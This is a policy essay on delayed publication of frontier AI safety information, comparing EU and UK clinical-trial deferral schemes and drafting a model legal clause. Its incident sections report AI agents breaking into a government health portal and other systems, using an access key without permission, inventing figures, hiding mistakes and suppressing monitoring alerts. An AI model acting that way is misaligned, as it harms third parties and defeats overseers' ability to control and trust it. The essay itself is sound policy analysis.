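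The calculation somewhat overstates the necessary penalty, since a developer caught early must publish and so loses part of the $4.1 million. It also leaves out damage to the company's reputation. But it could understate the penalty if the hidden method would reveal that a reassuring safety test was worthless, because the developer might then lose far more than $4.1 million by publishing.

The chance that a developer pays a fine is the chance that someone notices the violation multiplied by the chance that the authority then imposes the fine. In the United States, late trial results are likely to be noticed because the register is public, but so far no one has been fined for them. If an AI authority noticed 90% of violations but fined only one in twenty of the developers it caught, the chance of a fine would be 4.5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $90 million to deter late publication.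 A legislature would achieve more by making the fine automatic than by raising the maximum.

A daily fine is easy to make automatic. On 1 September 2027, another day of secrecy is worth about $23,000 to the developer, so a fine of $25,000 a day would remove the incentive to wait if it were certain to be imposed. The FDA's $10,000 a day would be too low until late January 2028, when the value of a day's secrecy would fall below that amount.

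The authority could also refuse further deferrals to a developer that publishes late, much as the Medical Research Council suspends funding. A six-month deferral for a method like item (b) protects about $7.5 million, so losing the next one would cost the developer more than it could gain by keeping the old secret. This sanction grows with the value of the developer's secrets and does not require a court to set a fine. It would not deter a company that was about to leave the market or had no more methods worth protecting, so the law would need the daily fine as well.

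A developer can still cheat by depositing a false or incomplete text, which is harder to discover than a missing one. False deposits should therefore carry the highest penalty. If the chance of being caught and fined is 5%, the penalty for item (b) would have to be at least $82 million, far above any in the Californian or New York law.

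## Why the European Union abolished deferrals for clinical trials

The European Union let sponsors defer the publication of clinical trial documents from January 2022, when its new trial register opened, until it abolished deferrals in June 2024. The reasons matter for AI because a simpler scheme might work if the problems came from the EU's software and trial categories, but an AI law should not allow deferrals if firms and regulators misuse any deferral rule.

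### The timetable of 2015

By law, the EU register is public unless a specific reason, such as commercial confidentiality, justifies keeping something back. EMA's *Appendix, on disclosure rules* (2015) turned this exception into a timetable with three categories of trial:

- Category 1 covered phase 1 trials and trials that check whether a generic or similar drug behaves like the original. The sponsor could defer the protocol, which is the detailed plan of the trial, for up to seven years after the trial ended.
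- Category 2 covered phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works and is safe in patients. The limit was five years.
- Category 3 covered trials of approved drugs in their usual use. The limit was normally 12 months.

The EMA set the maximum deferral at five years because developing a medicine takes about ten, and allowed two more for phase 1 trials because they start earlier. When a company used a trial in its application to sell the drug, the deferral ended once regulators decided on the application, even if the maximum had not been reached. Without a maximum, most trials would have stayed secret for good, because companies abandon about 80% of the drugs they test in people.

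Sponsors of category 1 trials could also hold back their results for 18 months beyond the normal 12, unless the trial involved children. The EMA took the 18 months from an international patent treaty, under which a patent application stays unpublished for that long. The total of 30 months matches the standard British deferral.

Some facts had to be public from the start, including the sponsor's name, the trial sites and the dates. The sponsor also had to justify its deferral, with a short reason published immediately and a more detailed one published later with the deferred documents.

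The EMA could have relied on redaction instead of deferrals. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) explains that the EMA expected redacting such complex documents to burden both sponsors and regulators. The EMA also assumed that most commercial secrets would no longer be secret when the deferral ended, so sponsors would have little left to redact.

### Nearly every request seems to have succeeded

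The EMA did not publish how many deferrals sponsors requested or regulators granted. The best account of the first year is *EU CTR Update* by PHUSE, an industry association for data specialists. *EU CTR Update* reported, from a look through the public entries up to August 2022 and from what sponsors said, that national regulators had granted most requests, if not all, and had not asked for shorter periods.

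This evidence is informal, but the procedure makes it plausible. In January 2023 the EMA told sponsors to expect comments mainly on the category of their trial, not on the deferral. The software did not prompt sponsors for a reason if the trial was in category 2. A sponsor could therefore postpone publication of a phase 3 trial's protocol for five years without explaining why, although the 2015 rules required a justification.

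A trial's category therefore largely determined how long its information could stay confidential. The sponsor proposed the category, and the national regulator could disagree. Moving a trial from category 2 to category 1 gave the sponsor two more years of secrecy for the protocol and a chance to postpone the results, so it had good reason to argue. Trials that combined phases 1 and 2 had to count as category 2. The EMA had wanted to automate publication, but without standard codes, software could not determine whether a trial stayed within a drug's approved uses, so officials had to check each classification. Nobody seems to have counted how often they disagreed with the sponsor.

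### The leak and the publication block

In July 2022 the EMA discovered that the register had published confidential documents from trials with deferrals, including regulators' questions, sponsors' answers and the regulators' assessment reports. These documents analyse the protocol in detail, so they can reveal much of what a deferral is supposed to protect.

The EMA switched off the register's search function on 9 August and spent the rest of the month checking every trial with a deferral. It then stopped publishing trials with deferrals if regulators had decided on the trial after mid-August. By the end of 2022, according to PHUSE, the public could see about 90 of the 214 trials that regulators had decided on. *CTIS transparency aspects* (2023), a set of EMA workshop slides, shows that the block was still in place in June 2023.

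For at least ten months, deferring a single document hid the whole trial. Readers could not see the sponsor's name or the start date, which the rules never allowed anyone to defer. This harmed the public more than the deferrals alone would have, and sponsors had not asked for it.

The 2015 timetable was hard to turn into software. A sponsor could choose different dates for different documents, and some documents had a separate date for each later version. A decision on whether to authorise the drug for sale could bring several of these dates forward. The regulators' assessment reports followed separate rules that depended partly on the sponsor's choices. According to Parexel's *How the new CTIS transparency rules may impact a Sponsor's document redaction*, the file for a single late-phase trial at several sites could contain 300 to 500 documents.

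An AI authority could leak a secret in the same way. If it asked the fictional developer how the testers chose their fine-tuning examples, the question and the answer would reveal part of item (b). This correspondence should stay confidential until the method's release date. The authority should also keep its public register separate from the deferred texts, so it can restrict access to the texts after a leak without taking the interim records offline.

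### Documents that were both deferred and redacted

If a document contained anything confidential, sponsors uploaded a complete version for regulators and a second version, which they could redact, for publication. The register published the second version when the deferral ended, so a reader might wait seven years for a protocol and then find parts of it missing.

In its draft guidance of 2022, the EMA encouraged sponsors to make a few redactions instead of asking for a long deferral. In January 2023 it added that deferring and redacting the same document was excessive, except for a few details that would still be sensitive years later, such as how a company makes the drug. National regulators had to enforce this, but may not have done so. Pink Sheet's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reported that some documents had whole pages redacted, and that there were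 concerns about a lack of "push back" from member states.

A deferral gives the public little if the firm can still redact the text on the release date. An AI law should therefore bar new commercial redactions on that date.

### The 2023 consultation

The EMA asked for comments on the transparency rules between 3 May and 28 June 2023. It wanted to simplify the system and reduce the risk of data breaches, and it promised in its *Review of transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)* that the changes would not weaken the protection of commercial information. It received 204 responses, more than 55% of them from sponsors and contract research organisations, which run trials for sponsors.

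Parexel, itself a contract research organisation, describes how the groups differed.

| Group | Should deferrals stay? | Is redaction enough protection without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | No compelling reason to keep them; some thought they harmed safety and trust | Mostly yes |
| Sponsors, both commercial and non-commercial | Leaned towards keeping them | Overwhelmingly no |
| Contract research organisations | Leaned towards keeping them | More than half said yes |

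Universities and other non-commercial sponsors sided with the companies, probably in part because redaction is a lot of work for anyone who runs a trial. The EMA's summary of the responses records interest in keeping deferrals if the register continued to publish many documents, because redacting them all would be too burdensome.

The EMA could therefore weaken the case for deferrals by publishing less. Respondents cared most about results, protocols, patient consent documents, clinical study reports and recruitment arrangements. They had little interest in insurance documents, the investigators' CVs or the regulators' questions.

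The EMA also had to consider whether companies would take their trials elsewhere. Parexel reports that the EMA acknowledged a decline in trial registrations in the EU, which some sponsors blamed on the transparency rules and their complexity.

### What replaced deferrals

The EMA's board adopted new rules on 5 October 2023, and they took effect on 18 June 2024. EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) identifies complexity and data security as the main problems with deferrals. The rules abolish deferrals for every category and reduce the number of documents that the register publishes. Sponsors now protect commercial secrets mainly by redacting them.

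The table compares the latest date that a sponsor could choose under the old rules with the date that now applies to everyone.

| Item | Latest date under the 2015 rules | Date since 18 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, category 1, adults only | Seven years after the trial ends | 30 months after the trial ends |
| Protocol, category 1, with children | Seven years after the trial ends | When the sponsor submits the results |
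| Protocol, category 2 | Five years after the trial ends | When the first country decides on the trial |
| Results, category 1, adults only | 30 months after the trial ends | 30 months after the trial ends |
| Results, categories 2 and 3 | Normally 12 months after the trial ends | When the sponsor submits them, normally within the same 12 months |
| Patient information sheet, category 1 | Seven years after the trial ends | Not published |
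| Patient information sheet, category 2 | Five years after the trial ends | When regulators decide on the trial |
| Investigator brochure (what is known about the drug so far) | Seven years for category 1, five for category 2 | Not published |
| Sponsors' answers to regulators' questions | Seven years for category 1, five for category 2 | Not published |

The change helped readers most with phase 2 and 3 trials. They can now read the protocol at the start of the trial, when patients can still decide whether to join. But the regulators' assessment reports will never appear on the register, so it is harder to see what the regulators thought of a trial.

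The new rules can delay publication for early trials in adults. A sponsor that did not ask for a deferral used to publish its protocol when regulators decided on the trial. Now the protocol is published 30 months after the trial ends. The law firm Allen & Overy points out in *Updated transparency rules for EU clinical trials* that the fixed delay gives sponsors more legal certainty, because nobody can extend or refuse it.

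Reports of serious breaches, urgent safety measures and unexpected events in these trials also stay secret until 30 months after the trial ends. Under the old rules, such a delay applied only if the sponsor chose it. The public still learns immediately if a sponsor halts a trial or ends it early. The equivalent in an AI law would be to announce that a developer had withdrawn a model but withhold the incident reports for years, which would be hard to defend for a model that people were using.

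The EU abolished the application for a deferral but kept a commercial delay for one group of trials. For a company with a new drug, this delay has much the same effect as a deferral, though it no longer fits the definition because 30 months is now the normal deadline.

### The release dates that disappeared

About 4,000 trials were open to the public on the day the new rules took effect, according to EMA's *Faster access to clinical trial information in Europe*. But for trials submitted before 18 June 2024, EMA publishes only the data that sponsors entered in the form. It publishes the documents only if the sponsor includes them in a later application, such as one to change the trial.

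Many deferred documents will therefore not be released on the dates that sponsors had accepted. Suppose a company registered a phase 3 trial in 2022 and agreed to publish the protocol five years after the trial ended. If the company never files another application containing the protocol, the register will not publish it. Readers can still request the protocol individually, but only if they know it exists. One file on the EU Clinical Trials Register contains only a notice that the document is "no longer subject to publication".

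Any legislature that later replaces an AI deferral scheme could make the same mistake. The original law should state that existing release dates still apply if the rules change. If the authority already holds the texts, it would need almost no resources to release them on those dates.

### How much sponsors redact now

No one appears to have published a measurement of redaction in the register since June 2024. The most detailed account is PHUSE's *Protecting Commercially Confidential Information (CCI)* (2026), a guide for sponsors. Sponsors do not have to justify each redaction. National regulators see both the redacted and unredacted versions and can reject a document with whole paragraphs missing, but the guide warns that they apply different standards. Bruckner's study found redacted outcomes, so regulators let at least some heavy redactions through.

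Sponsors can also avoid redaction by writing less. The guide recommends that they draft protocols for publication from the start and include only what is necessary. They can write "dose 1" and "dose 2" in place of the amounts, or refer to the investigator brochure for unpublished study results. Since the register no longer publishes the brochure, this withholds the information from the public without leaving a visible gap in the protocol. PHUSE recommended keeping secrets out of documents even when deferrals were available, so abolishing deferrals did not create this practice. But a sponsor that must publish its protocol before the trial starts has more reason to follow the advice.

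Regulators can keep redaction low by requiring companies to justify it. Under a separate policy, the EMA publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. For each passage a company wants to redact, it must explain what is innovative and how publication would harm the company. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk report that the EMA rejected 76% of these justifications in the policy's first year, and that redactions for commercial reasons affected only 0.01% of the published pages. Companies have fewer secrets left by that stage, so we should not expect such a low figure for a trial register. Still, the high rejection rate suggests that many of the claims were weak and that officials could identify them.

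The main thing the public lost with deferrals, at least on paper, was a set date for the release of withheld information. The new rules set no date for restoring redacted passages. The EMA expected sponsors to redact less over time, because commercial information becomes less sensitive, but a sponsor that published a redacted protocol in 2025 can leave the redactions in place.

### Did deferrals fail, or only this system?

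The general case against deferrals rests on how regulators handled the requests. They seem to have granted nearly all of them, and sponsors could ask for the maximum with little or no justification. Patients also objected to the delay itself. A stricter authority could have refused weak requests, but each of the EU's 27 countries had an interest in attracting trials and might have lost them to a neighbour by refusing.

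The EMA complained about the deferral system's complexity and security, not about sponsors who kept information secret without good cause. It also continued to accept commercial harm as a valid reason for delay, since it gave every early trial in adults 30 months. This evidence suggests that the EU abolished deferrals mainly because it could not run them reliably. Deferrals were also too easy to get, but the EU might have tolerated that weakness for longer.

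Software was only part of the problem, however. The EU system was complicated because its rules were designed to be fair, with separate dates for different documents and trials, and events that could end a deferral early. An AI scheme would be complex in the same way if it had different periods for test methods and training compute, extensions, and early release if a rival publishes. It would be manageable because it would handle few cases, perhaps 60 deferrals a year, whereas the EU register was expected to add about 500 trials a month.

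Neither explanation shows whether sponsors would have published on time. The register opened on 31 January 2022, so even a 30-month deferral for a trial that ended that day would have lasted until 31 July 2024. The EU abolished deferrals six weeks before that date, so no deferral of 30 months, five years or seven years had reached its full length. The publication block would have hidden many of the shorter ones from outsiders.

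### The British comparison

The United Kingdom adopted its current deferral rules in 2025, after the EU had decided to abolish its own. The UK definition of commercially confidential information closely matches the one in the EMA's 2015 rules, so both authorities were trying to protect much the same information. A British deferral covers only a registry entry and a summary of results, rather than the hundreds of documents per trial that the EU scheme covered. This supports the view that the EU's difficulties came largely from the design of its scheme, and that a regulator can run a simpler one.

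It is weaker evidence that deferrals serve the public. The HRA had never refused a phase 1 request under its old rules either, and a government may keep deferrals because companies like them.

The UK's decision also doesn't show what happens on the release date. Even for a trial that ended on the day the new British rules took effect, a 30-month deferral runs until 28 October 2028. Some deferrals under the older British process have presumably ended already. If the HRA published how many of them led to full registration and complete results on time, it would provide the evidence that the EU never collected.

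## Whether deferrals for frontier AI safety information would be credible

A deferral is credible if outsiders can reasonably expect the full text to appear on the release date and still be worth reading. No AI law has tested this yet, so the evidence has to come from the older regimes and from how AI developers have handled other disclosures.

### Five conditions

1. The commercial harm from publication fades within the deferral period.
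2. The information is still useful when it comes out.
3. Someone independent of the developer holds the full text from the start.
4. Release needs no new decision.
5. Withholding the text costs the developer more than it gains.

The commercial harm from disclosing evaluation methods and exact training compute probably fades fast enough for a deferral to work, because rivals catch up within months. This is less certain for training data. xAI argued in its lawsuit against California that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If that is right, any release date would be too early, because the datasets' value depends on secrecy. A company could say the same about any secret, so an authority should ask for evidence. Information that stays sensitive indefinitely,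 such as a supplier's terms, should still go only to the regulator.

How useful deferred information is depends on the reader. A customer choosing a model gets little from a test method published six months late, because the developer will probably be selling a newer model by then. Other developers may benefit more. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes OpenAI's view that examples of misbehaviour help other companies "as their systems reach similar capabilities". Open-weight developers are roughly four to seven months behind the leaders, so a method published after six months would reach many of them about when they need it. Researchers could also use it to check whether people were right to rely on an old, reassuring score. The second condition therefore holds for some readers, provided that everyone gets a good outline on time.

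The third condition fails in California and New York, where no authority has a stated right to the full model report. A law could fix this by requiring developers to deposit the report, but finding a suitable recipient is harder. Kolt and colleagues want governments that receive such information to have secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal power to act, and independence, a combination they think governments still have to develop. A recipient needs only security and independence to store a file until September, but it also needs technical competence to judge a deferral application.

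With a deposit in place, a law can meet most of the fourth condition, because the authority can publish the file without asking anyone. A dispute over dangerous passages or a lawsuit could still delay publication, so the developer should have to separate those passages and bring any challenge early.

The fifth condition is not met under current penalties. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, well below the roughly $4.1 million that the fictional developer's test method is still worth on its release date under the earlier assumptions.

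### How long developers have taken to disclose incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company told the government on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the break-in. It wrote that it had found no evidence the agent reached patient records.

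The email went to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for another nine days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

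OpenAI did not claim commercial confidentiality, so this is evidence about how a company behaves when it chooses its own disclosure date, not when a deferral ends. OpenAI waited until it had a complete account, when an earlier, incomplete one would have been better for the agency.

Six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on past cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that cases affecting a third party fall into this group, with an initial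 notice "as soon as possible". This would explain why the Medicare case was not among the six.

The most serious incidents therefore have no publication date. A developer may need longer to investigate them, but it could still commit to a date for publishing an interim record.

The table shows how long OpenAI took in cases where the date of discovery is known.

| What happened | OpenAI knew by | OpenAI disclosed it | Gap |
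|---|---|---|---|
| An agent broke into the Medicare portal | 12 August 2026 | 10 September, to the agency | 29 days |
| An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into task summaries | 9 August 2026 | 16 September, to the public | 38 days |
| Models hid mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 16 September, to the public | 69 days |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission and invented figures | 25 May 2026 | 16 September, to the public | 114 days |

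OpenAI had not announced any deadlines when it discovered these cases, so it did not break a promise. Its new targets are much shorter than the gaps, and its record of meeting them will be better evidence of how it treats a publication date.

In other cases, outsiders forced the disclosure. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after others had reported it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened.

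OpenAI disclosed its largest incident faster. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that the company announced this on 21 July. It later published technical and independent reports. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the company's review covers about 50 petabytes of data, costs over $500,000 a day and could take months. Spending that much on a review suggests that OpenAI did not mean to hide everything.

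### Model reports, safety frameworks and enforcement

Developers have also missed commitments to publish documents, reportedly including Google's voluntary promise to publish model reports. SB 53 has since made such reports compulsory.

The law is more flexible about safety frameworks. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a large developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes and justifies the change. A developer that promised in its framework to publish a test method by September could therefore remove the promise in August and still comply, so the release date belongs in a public register that the developer cannot edit.

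The first known complaint under SB 53 concerned a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reports that the dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough to require extra safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model wasn't, because an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The Attorney General's office replied that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which does not show whether it opened an investigation.

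On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relied on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state seeks an injunction, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

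The case also shows that a regulator may struggle to get information without a right to documents. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about six weeks before he sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still could not establish the full scope of the problem because the company had not answered the office's "detailed questions".

Private groups cannot sue under SB 53. Four of them have instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). These lawsuits put pressure on developers, but they take years and concern dangerous conduct in general, so they would not make a developer publish specific pages on a specific date.

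### What a deferral could improve

A deferral, unlike a permanent redaction or a vague summary, would tell readers what is missing and when it is due to be published. If the developer missed that date, readers would know.

A deferral might also lead developers to write more detailed disclosures. A developer that has to publish its fine-tuning recipe on the day of release has a strong reason to describe it in one vague sentence. If the recipe stayed secret for the first six months, the developer could describe it in full. But a deferral alone may not be enough, since European drug sponsors were advised to keep secrets out of their documents even when they could defer publication. The law must also specify what a method description has to contain, and the authority must reject descriptions with too little detail.

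### What a deferral could make worse

Some developers may already publish details they would rather keep secret, because their competitors publish similar details or their customers expect it. If deferrals become available, these developers may use them. An authority could refuse to defer any kind of detail that the developer published for its previous model. That would protect current openness, but it would also penalize the most open developers and discourage others from publishing such details.

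Developers may also stop recording sensitive findings. OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both in his lawsuit, according to the Associated Press. He was entitled to cite them, but other developers will have noticed that candid reports can become evidence against the company that wrote them. A deferral does not reduce this incentive to leave findings unrecorded, because the text eventually becomes public and a court can obtain it sooner.

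Penalizing omissions is a better remedy. The advocacy groups' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Investors can sue if such a filing omits a warning, so companies have a reason to include it. An AI law could similarly require developers to record how they ran each dangerous-capability test, and treat a missing record as a violation in itself.

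Finally, developers replace their models within months, so for some readers a deferral amounts to a refusal. This objection is decisive for test results, safeguard failures and incidents, which people need to know about while they are using the model. It is weaker for the details of a test method, because deferring those for six months is worse than publishing them immediately but better than never publishing them, which current law allows. If a legislature could get immediate publication without driving developers to write vaguer reports, it should prefer that to a deferral.

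### Comparison with regulators, auditors and evaluators on site

Three other arrangements would let an outsider read the full text without publishing it.

| Arrangement | Who reads the full text | When the public reads it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral with a deposit | The authority, from the start | On the release date | The public waits |
| Regulator-only disclosure | The authority, from the start | Never | The public must trust the authority to act |
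| Yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | An auditor that the developer pays | Never; it gets a redacted audit report | The auditor may arrive after people have stopped using the model |
| Evaluators on site | The evaluators, possibly before the text is finished | Only if their terms allow it | They depend on the developer for access |

Regulator-only disclosure suits urgent information. Kolt and colleagues propose a version in which governments would receive everything, including details of training runs. Independent experts, and developers that contribute their own reports, would receive only information about risks and safeguards. This gives developers a reason to take part, because those that contribute no reports would receive none of this information. They concede that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, the fictional developer's fine-tuning method is needed to interpret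 a safety test but also improves a model's scientific abilities.

Regulator-only disclosure can reveal more than voluntary publication does. OpenAI's first public batch contained six cases, which it described as an initial set. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents during testing. But governments have their own reasons to keep quiet, and a fixed release date binds the authority as well as the developer. The Australian documents, for example, show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

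Unlike a deposit, an audit can test whether the developer told the truth. California's legislature removed mandatory audits from SB 53 before passing it, and the law's author expects them to return eventually, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026 the state adopted rules on who may audit AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register, may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce their liability for harm.

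Evaluators inside a company could watch tests as they run, which would make them the best check on a developer that avoids writing things down. On 18 September 2026, California's governor signed an executive order that raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers on site at frontier developers. If this happens, the verifiers could also make deferrals more reliable, because someone who watched a test can confirm that the deposited file describes what the testers did, while a hash proves only that nobody changed the file.

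None of the three replaces publication, because the public would still have to rely on someone else's reading. They combine well with a deferral, since the period of secrecy is easier to accept if an evaluator has read the method and can object.

### A model clause

The following clause combines the rules from the earlier steps.

1. By the day on which a third party first gets access to a model, the developer must publish a model report. The report must cover the results and methods of dangerous-capability tests, what the safeguards cover and how often they fail, and the training compute.
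2. The developer may apply to defer the details of a test method, or the exact training compute, if competitors would probably use them against it. It must still publish an outline of the method, or a range for the compute, on time.
3. The developer may not defer test results, known failures, incidents or any passage that contradicts its public statements.
4. The developer must apply at least 28 days before the report is due. It must submit the full text, evidence of the likely harm and a draft interim record. The authority has 10 days to decide. A late decision does not move the release date.
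5. The deferral period is three months for training compute, without extension. It is six months for a test method, or up to 12 if the developer shows that the method will keep its value longer. It runs from the due date of the report on the first model that the developer tested with substantially the same method.
6. The developer must request an extension at least 60 days before the release date, with new evidence, and the authority has 30 days to decide. No extension may take the total beyond 12 months. If the authority has not decided by the release date, the text becomes public 30 days later.
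7. The authority must publish the deposited text on the release date, or sooner if anyone else publishes substantially the same method. It may not accept new commercial redactions.
8. The developer must put any passage that would help an attacker in a separate file. The authority reviews that file periodically, and the release date does not apply to it.
9. A permanent public register must show the interim record, the release date and a hash of each deferred file.
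10. If a deposited text is false or incomplete, the developer must pay $25,000 for every day from the release date until it supplies the correct text. It must also pay a fixed penalty that reflects how rarely the authority will detect such a violation, and it may not defer anything in its next model report.
11. The developer must bring any legal challenge to a release date within 30 days of the decision that set it.
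12. The clause applies only to models released after it takes effect. Release dates remain valid if the law later changes.

Under the clause, the fictional developer's exact training compute would still be released on 1 June 2027 and its test method on 1 September. The design of its misuse classifier and the 12 dangerous prompts fall under paragraph 8.

### A serious incident during the deferral

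Suppose the developer learns on 10 June 2027 that someone has used the model to plan a biological attack. Investigators and other developers may need the deferred method, because it shows how much dangerous help a fine-tuned copy of the model can give. But the clause as drafted keeps the method secret until September.

Publishing the method automatically after any serious incident would be simple, but it would give developers a new reason not to report incidents, because reporting one would make their secret public. Paragraph 7 should instead let the authority share the method immediately with people who need it, under a duty of confidentiality, and require the authority to decide within five business days whether the public needs it too.

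The authority also has to learn of the incident. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident under that law only if it causes death or injury. Developers might therefore never report a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal, so the new power should also apply to incidents that victims, employees or other governments report.

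### A leak

On 10 May 2027 an anonymous user posts what appears to be the deferred section on a public forum. If the post contains an exact copy of the file, anyone can compute its hash and see that it matches the one in the register. A retyped or shortened copy will not match. Publishing hashes therefore has a small drawback, since a competitor with an exact copy can confirm that the stolen text is genuine.

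Paragraph 7 would end the deferral at once, because "anyone else" includes a thief. This makes sense if the text has spread, since competitors already have it and the deferral keeps it only from readers who avoid stolen documents. But if the forum deletes the copy after an hour, competitors may not have seen it, and official publication would give it to them. The clause should give the developer five business days to have the copy removed. After that, the authority would publish the text if competitors could still easily find it.

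The 12 dangerous prompts are in a separate file, so this leak does not expose them. If the authority was the source of the leak, it should keep the register online while it investigates, and the developer should be able to claim compensation for the months of secrecy it lost.

### A successor model

The developer releases its next model on 15 June 2027, after testing it with a slightly improved version of the method. It applies for a new six-month deferral and argues that publishing the old text in September would reveal the new one.

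If the two methods are substantially the same, the period still runs from 1 March under paragraph 5, and both the old and new texts become public on 1 September. The authority could judge whether they are substantially the same by comparing what each version achieves. The old method raised scores on a public chemistry test by 11 points. If the new one raises them by 12, most of its value comes from the old method, and the developer should get a new deferral only for the passage that describes the improvement. If the new one raises them by 20, it may deserve its own six-month deferral, but the old text still becomes public on 1 September.

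The developer might also withdraw the first model in June and claim that nobody needs its test method any more. The clause makes no exception for this, because readers can still use the method to judge the score the developer published in March and the tests it ran afterwards.

### A sale or insolvency

Suppose the developer runs out of money and, on 1 July 2027, sells the model to one company and the test method to another. The interim record binds a company that takes over the model, but the buyer of the method could say it never promised anything. The clause should therefore bind anyone who acquires the model, the method or the deferred text.

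The release date lowers the price of the method. On the earlier assumptions, permanent secrecy from 1 July would be worth about $5.8 million, while two more months of secrecy are worth about $1.7 million. The buyer can see the date in the register, so it has no reason to pay the higher price or to complain about publication in September. The seller's creditors, however, have reason to object and may ask a bankruptcy court to stop publication while they look for a better offer. American bankruptcy law generally freezes action against a bankrupt company's property, except by governments enforcing safety rules. The authority should have the law state that publication serves public safety, to improve its chances of qualifying for this exception.

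Fines would not deter an insolvent developer, but the authority can still publish the text, which it has held since February. The separate file of dangerous prompts is a bigger worry because the staff who knew how to reproduce and fix the problem may have left. The clause should require the developer to give its notes on unfixed flaws to the authority before the sale closes.
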